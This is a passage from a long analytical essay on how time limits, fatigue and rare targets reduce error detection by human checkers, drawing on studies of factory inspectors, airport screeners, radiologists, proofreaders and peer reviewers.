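If τ is 10 seconds, prevalence is 2%, each missed defect costs $50 and labour costs one cent a second, the best time is 23 seconds, in which the checker finds 90% of the defects. If a miss matters to the checker only as much as losing $15, because somebody else deals with the consequences, the best time for the checker is 11 seconds, in which they find 67%. If it matters less than $5 to them, their best time is zero. Lower prevalence also shortens the best time, and researchers who study luggage and medical images have found that people quit earlier when targets are rare.

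People do not make this calculation at work, and irrelevant things can affect when they stop. In earlier visual search experiments, an eye-catching but irrelevant object made people give up sooner when there was no target and miss more targets when there was one. *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023) tested whether instructions could prevent this. Telling people to concentrate on speed or on accuracy changed the size of the effect but did not remove it, so a reminder to be careful is unlikely to prevent every premature stop.

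The chip inspectors at IBM missed fewer flaws when they had 50% more time than usual, though their usual speed may have been economical for the company.

A minimum viewing time would prevent the quickest decisions and still let checkers spend longer on hard items. But checkers might not use the added seconds to search, and the chip inspectors found slow speeds tedious.

### Decline with time on task

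Accuracy can also fall during a long session even without a timer. Detection often gets worse during sustained watching for rare events, which psychologists call vigilance. See and colleagues report that both time pressure and long shifts reduce the quality of inspection, and they give a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual work. They also expect a larger decline when a machine searches for defects and a person only supervises it.

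The decline may first appear as slower work. According to *Better Than Hit or Miss*, an article in the foundry trade magazine *Modern Casting*, people lean forward, shift posture more often, report more discomfort and take more time as inspection sessions lengthen. In Coury and Drury's experiment, discomfort, fatigue and boredom also tended to increase between the start and end of each condition, regardless of the pace.

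If tiredness makes searching less efficient, its effect depends on who controls the time. Suppose τ rises from 10 to 12.5 seconds during the afternoon. A self-paced checker who used to spend 10 seconds on each item can keep finding 63% of the defects by spending 12.5 seconds, but output falls by 20%. On a conveyor that still allows 10 seconds, output stays the same and detection falls to 55%. The self-paced checker's fatigue would show up in the factory's production figures, but the conveyor worker's extra misses would go unnoticed until somebody re-checked the items.

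A pace that works in a short morning trial may therefore be too fast by the end of a shift. Schlegel and Beneke's proposed trials would need to last as long as the real job, or at least include checkers who have already worked for several hours.

### Targets without a conveyor

Many checkers now work through a list on a screen, where each item stays until they finish with it. They can still be under pressure from a quota, such as a pharmacy's target for prescriptions per shift, or from a limit on how long customers wait.

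A target per shift is a per-lot limit, and it allows checkers to give hard items more time. But extra time spent on early items leaves less for later ones. Suppose a checker has 600 seconds for 60 similar items, with τ = 10 seconds, and spends 12 seconds on each of the first 40. That leaves 6 seconds each for the last 20. Detection is 70% for the early items and 45% for the late ones. Overall detection is 62%, just below the 63% from a steady pace, yet the checker misses more than half of the defects in the final third of the batch.

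Response-time targets often run from the moment an item arrives, so they include the wait before anyone looks at it. If an item has a 15-minute limit and has waited 12 minutes, the checker has three minutes left. The time available for each check therefore depends on how long the queue is, even though nobody has set a time for the check itself.

The standard model of a single queue shows how strong this pressure can be. If items arrive at random and checking times vary widely, the average time from arrival to completion is

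1 ÷ (items the checker can handle per hour − items arriving per hour)

A checker who takes a minute per item can handle 60 an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to completion is six minutes. If arrivals rise to 75 an hour and management still wants a six-minute average, the checker has to handle 85 an hour and can spend only 42 seconds on each. With τ = 30 seconds, the miss rate rises from 14% to 24%. Because there are also more items, 2.7 times as many defects escape each hour, assuming the same prevalence.

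Setting a fair target is difficult even with good intentions. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* notes that standard methods of measuring work do not readily yield a speed for inspection. An observer can time an assembly job because it ends when the parts are in place, but an inspection ends whenever the checker decides to stop looking. Timing checkers therefore shows how long they search, but not how long they should. A quota based on the fastest checkers could adopt the pace of those who stop too soon.

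Studies of screen-based inspection often identify time pressure as an influence without measuring its effect. A report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines ultrasonic tests of nuclear plants in which examiners analyse recorded data. At two plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, examiners had missed flaws that were clearly visible when people later reviewed the recordings. The researchers interviewed seven experts, who named time pressure, experience, equipment and teamwork as influences on examiners' reliability. Time pressure is therefore a plausible cause of such misses, but interviews cannot show how many more flaws the examiners would have found with more time.

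## Luggage and medical images: rare targets and hurried reading

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Both screeners and radiologists decide how long to spend on each image, even after seeing hundreds with no target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

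### Miss rates rise as targets become rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how often people miss targets as they become rarer. Volunteers searched displays somewhat like those on a luggage screener's monitor, for as long as they wanted, and then reported whether a target was there. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. They were also quicker to report that there was no target when targets were rare. The researchers proposed that after a long run of empty displays, people give up in less time than they usually need to find a target.

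The escape rate still falls as targets become rarer. Per 1,000 displays, these figures give 35 missed targets at 50% prevalence and 3 at 1%. But if the volunteers had kept their miss rate at 7%, they would have missed fewer than one per 1,000 at 1% prevalence.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) used a similar design. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among up to 18 blurred grey photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food. They pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Each person searched 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, so the longest block contained only 20 tools. Half of the participants could also press a third key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

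| Displays with a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with the key, before corrections | Tools missed with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, both groups had a miss rate about three times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%, even though the researchers had told them how rare the tools would be and warned them against answering "no" automatically.

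### Quitting early and demanding more evidence

A checker who misses a visible target has either failed to look at it or looked at it and let it pass. Rare targets can lead to both mistakes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which people have two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long they search before they answer "nothing here". The identification threshold is how much evidence they need before they call something a target, and it corresponds to the criterion in signal detection theory.

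Both thresholds can shift for sensible reasons. In the cost calculation for self-paced checkers, the best time was 23 seconds per item at 2% prevalence. With the same costs, the best time falls to 7 seconds at 0.4% prevalence, and the checker finds half of the defects instead of 90%. At 0.2%, searching costs more than it saves.

The criterion shifts in the same direction. Take a checker with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. At 50% prevalence, the best criterion detects 84% of targets, with a false alarm rate of 16%. At 2%, the best criterion detects only 17%, with almost no false alarms. This minimizes total errors, but a checker looking for bombs would miss 83% of them.

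Researchers start by calculating d′ to tell the mechanisms apart. For Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, d′ is about 3.7 at all three prevalences. The false alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06% as the miss rate rose, so these participants had become less willing to say "yes" but no worse at telling tools from other objects. The calculation is based on only about 17 false alarms in total, but Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when striking results are easier to publish, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

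A stable d′ does not rule out early quitting, though. A shorter search lowers both detections and false alarms, so the totals can look the same as they would under a stricter criterion.

A luggage experiment with very common targets more cleanly separates haste from a change in how much evidence people require. According to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people who found a target in 98% of bags made more false alarms, but their "yes" answers did not get faster, so the amount of evidence they required had changed without their hurrying. If misses at low prevalence came only from giving the frequent answer too fast, these people should have started giving fast, careless "yes" answers.

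Eye tracking provides evidence of incomplete searching. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) reports that in more than a third of the cases where radiologists miss a cancer, they never look at the area around it. It also attributes most errors in laboratory searches for rare targets to people answering before they have looked at the target. Rarity therefore cuts searches short, as well as making people more reluctant to say "yes". As in factory inspection, extra time improves the search more than the judgement.

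### Did people see the target and press the wrong key?

Fleck and Mitroff's alternative explanation was that many participants noticed the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. With the correction key, misses at 2% prevalence dropped from 27% to 10%, and 94% of all corrections were of missed tools. Participants without the key also seemed to realise their mistakes. After missing a rare tool, they slowed down by about 0.16 seconds on the next display, even though nobody had told them they were wrong. They answered about 0.23 seconds faster before a miss than before a successful detection.

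In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could correct their responses still missed 4% of targets at 50% prevalence and 10% at the two lower prevalences. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the study could easily have failed to detect a real effect of that size. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves therefore goes further than their results.

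Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then tried the correction key with simulated X-ray luggage. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones, so habitual key presses could not fully explain the misses. People can far more easily overlook a weapon, or doubt that it is one, in a jumble of overlapping objects than in a few separate photographs on a white background.

Another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that haste mattered less than one might expect. They penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets", and participants slowed down but still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that participants may have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by judging how much time had passed. Both objections are reasonable, and a minimum viewing time in a workplace could cause the same problems.

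Hasty key presses probably matter more in some jobs than in others. Participants in the tool experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff cite 3 to 5 seconds for a bag at an airport checkpoint and 30 to 90 seconds for an X-ray in a hospital, where a radiologist may read fewer than 100 images a day. A checkpoint screener could plausibly answer "no" by accident, and letting the screener run the belt backwards would be an inexpensive safeguard. A radiologist is much less likely to press the wrong key from habit. Fleck and Mitroff therefore expected the rarity of targets to matter little in radiology, and they cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) that found it had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

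### Rare cancers, weapons and factory defects

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the images the hospital's radiologists were reading. The added mammograms carried fictitious names, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing anything odd. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

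The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

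A stricter criterion in the clinic does not fully account for these figures, which correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If the clinic's readers had only said "yes" more readily, they would have had to flag 42% of the healthy women to find 88% of the cancers. The gap in d′ could be chance, since there were only 50 cancers and just one radiologist read each of them in the clinic, or a quiet session devoted to the test could have helped. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, but interruptions and haste would have made the clinic's readers less accurate. They do not report reading times, so we cannot tell how much of the difference was due to speed. Nor does the clinic's 30% miss rate show how many cancers radiologists ordinarily miss, because a radiologist had originally read some of the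 mammograms as normal.

Newly trained airport screeners show the same effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues had them search five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others, and the screeners detected them better in the fourth. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifts, so training does not seem to protect against the effect.

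The shift towards saying "no" is larger when people learn after every item whether they were right. Almost every message confirms that there was nothing to find, so they learn how rare targets are. In an experiment on spotting road hazards that Caruso and colleagues describe, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. They infer that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for workplaces where nobody gives immediate feedback. Yet Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback, and without the correction key their miss rate still tripled when tools were rare. The mammogram results are consistent with this.

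Factory researchers had taken up the question decades earlier. Harris (1968) and Fox and Haslegrave (1969), for example, studied inspection at different defect rates. By 1973, researchers reporting on a long factory trial could write that studies usually found detection falling as quality improved. Embrey tested whether people adjust their criterion when the defect rate changes, and found that they adjusted it appropriately between sessions if they received feedback, and within a session if someone had warned them. This fits the later results on feedback. The "appropriate" adjustment to rarer defects is to reject less readily, so accurate information about prevalence can raise the miss rate. If a factory improves its production process and tells its inspectors, they may catch a smaller share of the defects that remain.

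The orange sorters are an exception, since they removed the same share of bad oranges whether 10% or 50% of the fruit was bad. In the laboratory, the miss rate roughly doubled when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. The sorters picked bad oranges out of a moving stream and didn't have to record a verdict on each one, so they had no "nothing here" key to press from habit. They also came across bad oranges often, even at 10%.

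### Targets that almost never appear

A particular kind of target can be extremely rare even when targets as a group are not. This is hard to study in a laboratory, because showing a target 20 times at a rate of once in 1,000 images takes 20,000 images. Mitroff and Biggs (2013) avoided this problem in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden objects.

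The data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of forbidden object, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for objects that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

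The cause is somewhat uncertain because players of the game had little practice at recognising the rarest objects, and some of those objects may have been harder to see. Also, nobody's safety depended on the result. Mitroff suggests that players learned how often each object appeared and gave the rarest ones low priority. If professionals do the same, a good average detection rate can hide a very low rate for one kind of target. In mammography, about 0.5% of cases have cancer, but architectural distortion, one possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

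### Reading scans at double speed

In these studies people mostly chose their own pace, so something else could have caused both the quick answers and the misses. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) controlled the pace in a pilot study of how faster reporting affects radiologists' errors. They first measured how long each of five hospital radiologists usually took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

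| Speed | Scans read | Major misses | Major misses per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Double | 60 | 16 | 27 |

Four of the five radiologists had more major misses at double speed. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but its size is very uncertain. If the scans are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.1 to 6 times.

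The percentages are also misses per scan, which would equal miss rates only if every scan contained exactly one major abnormality. Their ratio, however, can be compared with the detection curve. Under random search, doubling the time squares the miss rate, so a ratio of 16 to 6 would mean that the radiologists missed 14% of major abnormalities at normal speed and 38% at double speed. These estimates are rough, because some misses were probably errors of judgement and the ratio itself is so uncertain.

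In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases and long periods of fast reading. Muroff and Berlin reviewed the literature and found that many other studies were also small, with a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, as Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports. They also noted that slower radiologists often say they are being more careful, which implies that faster colleagues are less careful. Comparing colleagues cannot settle whether that is true because, as in factories, the faster reader may simply be more skilled.

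Records of ordinary work offer more cases but are harder to interpret. Ivanovic and colleagues looked for risk factors for errors in neuroradiology, the reading of scans of the brain and nervous system. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* links the errors both to slower reading and to shifts with more scans. Slow reading can accompany errors without causing them, because a difficult scan takes longer and is easier to get wrong. A busy shift may leave less time per scan, or it may tire the radiologist, and these explanations would call for different limits on workload.

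It is also unclear whether haste makes the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues expected tighter time limits to produce a stricter criterion and a lower d′, but neither effect was significant. They point out that experiments with short deadlines tend to use simpler displays, which could hide the harm from time pressure.

### Remedies for rarity

The effect of rarity has proved hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists most of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried. These included forcing people to answer more slowly, having them search in pairs, adding frequent targets alongside the rare ones and putting several targets in one display. Only one remedy helped people find more rare targets. People searched in short bursts with common targets and feedback, followed by long stretches with rare targets and no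 feedback. They carried the expectation that targets were common into the long stretches, and they also raised more false alarms.

The newly trained screeners were still detecting threats better in their fifth set of bags, when threats were rare again straight after the set with many. Practice may have contributed, because everyone had the sets in the same order. These results do not show whether the benefit of one burst of threats would last a whole shift, or whether screeners would learn to ignore bursts that came every morning.

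Most airports worldwide use a related method, in which software projects images of fictional weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage so that screeners encounter threats more often. The fictional threats also serve as seeded errors, which let the airport estimate the probability of detection. Projecting only familiar weapons, however, might do little to help screeners detect unusual threats. In an experiment on searching for letters, occasional test displays with a known target and feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the particular letter appeared in those displays.

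Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use inserted test cases in mammography too, to assess their radiologists. The cases look less promising as a way to catch more cancers, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found them no more sensitive than having two people read each mammogram.

Employers could also change how many targets people believe they have missed, or reward them more for finding targets. When Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets on some empty displays, people became more willing to say "yes" and found more of the rare targets. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, which made people too ready to report cancer instead of too reluctant. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation also helps.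 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that larger rewards for some targets made people better at finding them when they were rare. Unlike false feedback, rewards do not require employers to deceive their staff, who might stop trusting the feedback if they found out. Showing people where they had looked, which could have reduced incomplete searching, did not improve their performance.

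Remedies that work by making people readier to say "yes" have to be worth the extra false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 30 of them have cancer. If their radiologists performed as they did in the laboratory in Evans and colleagues' study, rather than as they did in the clinic, they would find about 5 more cancers and recall about 700 more healthy women. Actual screening programmes would have different figures, because the researchers chose the test mammograms to cover a range of difficulty. But when targets are this rare, a small rise in the false alarm rate affects far more people than a large rise in the detection rate.

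## Proofreading and checking documents for errors

Proofreaders, like radiologists, search for something that is usually absent, but they have learned to read text for its meaning. Skilled readers do not study every letter, so a wrong letter is easy to miss. Other errors cannot be detected from the text alone, because the sentence is well formed and only the fact in it is wrong. The share of errors a checker finds therefore depends heavily on the kind of error, as it did with the chip inspectors.

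### Reading for meaning and reading for errors

In ordinary reading, the eyes rest on a word for a little over a fifth of a second and then jump ahead. They skip some words, especially predictable ones. Readers have usually recognised a skipped word while looking at the one before it. When a word doesn't fit the sentence, readers tend to slow down at once or look back.

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of 96 young adults as they read single sentences on a screen. Participants first read for meaning and answered occasional questions. They then proofread other sentences, a third of which contained an error made by swapping two letters. The swap produced a non-word for half of the participants, such as "trcak" for "track", and a real but wrong word for the other half,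 such as "trial" for "trail" in "The runners trained for the marathon on the trial behind the high school."

| | Group looking for non-words | Group looking for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for meaning, words per minute | 327 | 304 |
| Proofreading, words per minute | 299 | 226 |
| Errors found | 89% | 81% |
| Correct sentences wrongly flagged | 2% | 3–4% |

Looking for non-words slowed people by 9%, and looking for wrong words slowed them by 26%. Despite taking longer, the group looking for wrong words did worse, with a d′ of 2.5 compared with 3.1 for the group looking for non-words. Because d′ measures how well people distinguish errors from correct words, separately from how willing they are to report errors, the lower score does not simply reflect more reluctance to report them.

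People spent the extra time on different words depending on the type of error they were looking for. When people looking for non-words first reached a rare word, they spent about 12% longer on it than in ordinary reading, but they spent no longer on common words. People looking for wrong words slowed down on common words too, because a common word can also be the wrong one. They went back to the faulty word in 46% of cases, compared with 28% for non-words, and spent 0.7 seconds on it in total.

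Both groups skipped fewer words than in ordinary reading, but they still skipped about 11% of the faulty words the first time through. Readers can also look at a misspelling and see the word they expect. Studies that Schotter and colleagues review found that people notice "sleat" for "sleet" more often than "grean" for "green", apparently because "green" is more common and comes to mind so easily. People also overlook a wrong word more often when it sounds like the right one, so they miss "mail" for "male" more often than "mile" for "male". Readers also detect errors less reliably in words that are highly predictable from the context.

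These conditions favoured the proofreaders. They read one sentence at a time, had to judge each one, and saw the word "INCORRECT!" for three seconds after every mistake. One in three sentences contained an error. A carefully prepared report might have one error in several pages, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss a larger share of errors when they are that rare.

### Detection by type of error

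Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, has collected results on human error from many fields. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives these ranges for people who examine every word or formula. He calls the figures for the three types of spreadsheet error rough.

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Misspelling that forms a non-word | 85–95% |
| Misspelling that forms another word | about 70% |
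| Typing or pointing slip in a spreadsheet | 85–99% |
| Wrong formula in a spreadsheet | 40–60% |
| Wrong or incomplete spreadsheet model | about 0% |

Participants in Schotter and colleagues' study found 81% of the wrong words, more than the 70% Panko reported. They knew what to look for because the instructions described misspellings "that spell check cannot catch". A proofreader who also has to watch for bad grammar, inconsistent headings and missing references would probably do worse.

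Panko puts detection of grammatical errors far below 70%, but the rate varies with the kind of error. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen found this variation in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, in which Danish high school students underlined errors as they read for comprehension. Detection seems to depend on how much of the text the reader has to combine to see that something is wrong. A reader can reject "trcak" without knowing the rest of the sentence. Rejecting "it plaster itself on the mountain" requires connecting the verb to its subject. In "this snow that is never building up", the grammar is fine and only the surrounding argument shows that "never" is wrong.

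*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* reports an experiment with 24 people in each age group. The older adults found spelling errors as well as the younger ones did, but they missed more errors of grammar and meaning, especially in difficult passages. Differences in vocabulary did not explain the gap. This fits the idea that errors of grammar and meaning take more attention to find than simple misspellings do. If so, haste or tiredness should make them harder to catch to a greater degree.

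A missing word gives the proofreader nothing to look at, and fluent readers often supply a missing "the" without noticing, though the faulty grammar is a clue. A budget that omits a whole cost may contain no such clue, because the remaining lines can be correct and add up to the stated total. Panko classes such omissions as modelling errors, which checkers almost never find.

Wrong facts and figures range from obvious to undetectable. A reader may notice a salary with an extra zero, but 1978 looks just as plausible as 1987. A checker who doesn't know the correct date won't find the error by studying the sentence for longer. In the terms used for factory inspection, the task is data-limited, and the remedy is to compare the figure with its source. People sometimes miss errors even when they know the correct fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people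 answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah.

In spreadsheets, a modest detection rate is a serious problem because one wrong formula can make the final result wrong. Panko reports that people write 95% to 98% of formulas correctly. If a spreadsheet has 100 original formulas, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that it contains at least one error is 87%. In experiments with seeded errors, individual checkers found 50% to 60% of them. If a checker finds 55% of the wrong formulas, the chance that the spreadsheet still contains an error is 60%. A checker who found 90% would reduce that chance to 18%, but that detection rate is well above what people achieved in the experiments.

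Checkers who save time by examining only the complicated formulas will probably miss most of the errors, because short formulas are usually far more numerous. Long formulas are still more likely to be wrong, according to Panko, who also found that checkers detect a smaller share of the errors in them. It therefore makes sense to spend longer on the hard formulas, as it does for any self-paced checker to spend longer on hard items.

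### The missing speed curve

Nobody seems to have measured how error detection in proofreading changes across several set reading speeds, using the same kinds of error and text. The closest experiments used a single speed or a single time limit. They show which errors people find more easily under those conditions, but not how many more people would find with an extra minute.

Schotter and colleagues' results do not show how speed affects proofreading accuracy. At their participants' reading rates, a 1,000-word document would take 3.3 minutes to read for meaning and 4.4 minutes to proofread for wrong words. The extra 1.1 minutes presumably helped, but the experiment did not measure how many errors people would have found without it. The group looking for non-words was faster and more accurate because its errors were easier to find, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of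 speed.

Schotter and colleagues note that earlier experimenters generally told participants to emphasise speed, because readers who took their time might have found nearly every error. The detection rates in those experiments may therefore be lower than careful proofreaders would achieve. Schotter and colleagues suggest repeating their own experiments with an emphasis on speed.

Random search is a poor basis for calculating how proofreading accuracy changes with speed, because proofreaders mostly go through a line in order. Under that model, someone who found 81% of wrong words at 226 words per minute would find half of them at about 540. But that is well above the speed at which the same people read for meaning, when they already skipped about a fifth of the words that later held the errors, so detection might fall sharply before they reached it. The model also assumes that people would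 find every error given enough time, although some of the misses may have come from people who didn't know the correct spelling.

Panko advises checkers to work slowly. He bases this partly on research showing that people make more errors when they write fast, and partly on software inspection, where individual inspectors find 40% to 60% of defects, and fewer when rushed. Proofreaders probably also miss more errors when they rush, but neither line of evidence includes a proofreading speed in words per minute.

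### Familiar text

Levy (1983) found that people detected more spelling errors in a limited time when they already knew the passage. A follow-up, *Proofreading familiar text*, corrected a possible flaw in the original design and found that people proofread familiar text both faster and more accurately. Familiarity therefore improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy, as better lighting does in a factory.

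People who already understand a passage probably have more attention to spare for the spelling, which would explain why familiarity helps them find errors. The follow-up supports this to some extent, because easier recognition of individual words could not account for the whole benefit. The benefit might seem surprising, since familiar words are more predictable and errors in predictable words are easier to miss.

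Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that students were worse at detecting errors in their own essays than in other people's. Writers know what they meant to say and can easily read that instead of what is on the page. So a colleague who has already read the document once may be a better proofreader than either its author or someone who has never seen it, at least for spelling. This advantage might not extend to factual errors, which a second reading does not correct.

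### When software marks some of the errors

Spell-checkers find many non-words instantly, which should leave people more time for the errors that software misses. Dennis Galletta and colleagues (2005) tested this by asking 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged as errors. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker groups by their verbal scores on university admission tests.

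| | Effect of turning the software on |
|---|---|
| Errors that the software flagged | Both groups corrected more, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones |
| Correct passages that it flagged | Both groups spoiled more of them |
| Errors that it missed | The stronger students left about twice as many uncorrected, and lost their lead over the weaker ones |

A company that counted only the flagged errors would conclude that the software had improved everyone's work.

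Galletta and colleagues suggested that the stronger students relied on the software too much and stopped searching. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) offers another possible explanation. A strong speller may notice a doubtful word, hesitate, and then accept it because the software has not marked it. A weak speller would have missed the word anyway, so the software makes less difference. In that case the stronger students were still searching, but the software changed their decisions. Galletta and colleagues measured performance by the errors left in the letter, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Eye tracking could help to do so, as it did with the misses in radiology.

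If people using checking software miss errors because they stop searching, a minimum reading time might help them catch some of those errors. If they find an error but defer to the software, more time will help little, and they need to know what the software cannot detect.

Changing how readily the software flags words can also help. Gadala and colleagues gave 47 people a simulated spell-checker that highlighted suspicious words, and asked them to correct as many spelling errors as they could within a time limit. The participants knew the tool made mistakes. On the easier passages, a more sensitive setting reduced the stronger spellers' mistakes by 30%, counting both missed errors and wrong changes. The best setting depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. People were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them, so letting them choose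 their own setting may not help.

### Papers with planted flaws

Some checkers have to judge whether a document's argument is sound. Scientific journals send papers to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who look for flaws and advise the editor on whether to publish. Researchers have measured how well reviewers find flaws by planting errors in papers before sending them out.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the paper's authorship from reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports significantly changed the number they found.

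A larger trial followed at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers about randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They sent the papers to about 600 reviewers at intervals of several months. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day's training, another received a self-teaching package and a third got no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, later reported the detection rates for all the groups together:

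| | Major errors found, out of nine | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Paper 2 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Paper 3 | 3.00 | 33% |

Individual reviewers differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one reviewer in six found more than half of the major errors.

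The trial may understate reviewers' ability to find errors. The reviewers were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which could have reduced their effort, although knowing they were being assessed could have increased it. Reviewers may also notice an error without mentioning it, and one who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third, since the paper already deserves rejection.

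Early stopping of that kind cannot be the main explanation, however. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had not already found enough to condemn the paper, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. The error that reviewers detected most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

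The reviewers might have found most of the errors with more time, and the results do not rule this out because the trial did not set a reviewing time. Reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. If random search were the only limit, someone who found 29% of the errors in 110 minutes would find half of them in about three hours and 45 minutes. Reviewing times varied a great deal, but comparing slow reviewers with fast ones would not settle whether more time would have been enough, just as it does not settle the matter for radiologists.

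Other results from the trial suggest that time was not the main limit. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, without taking significantly longer. On the third paper, all three groups spent less time than before, yet the untrained group's average rose to 2.71. This does not mean that working faster helped, because the papers differed and some of the weaker reviewers had dropped out. But if reviewers had missed errors mainly for lack of time, they would probably have found fewer when they spent less time.

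The benefit of training reviewers was small and no longer clear after about six months. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. A day's course is unlikely to replace years of experience with statistics and trial design. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier research that linked extended training in those subjects with better reviewing.

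Given these trials and Panko's detection rate of almost zero for modelling errors, readers probably miss more than half of some kinds of error, however slowly they read. Those kinds of error therefore have no half-detection throughput.

An average detection rate across all types of error can hide poor detection of the serious ones. Suppose a paper contains ten misspellings and ten flaws in its method, and a careful reader finds nine of the misspellings and three of the flaws. The overall detection rate is 60%, even though the reader has missed most of the errors that could make the paper's conclusion wrong. Slowing down might reveal the tenth misspelling, but finding the other seven flaws may require a reader who knows more about the method or who can check the paper against the original data.

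## Software inspection and lines read per hour

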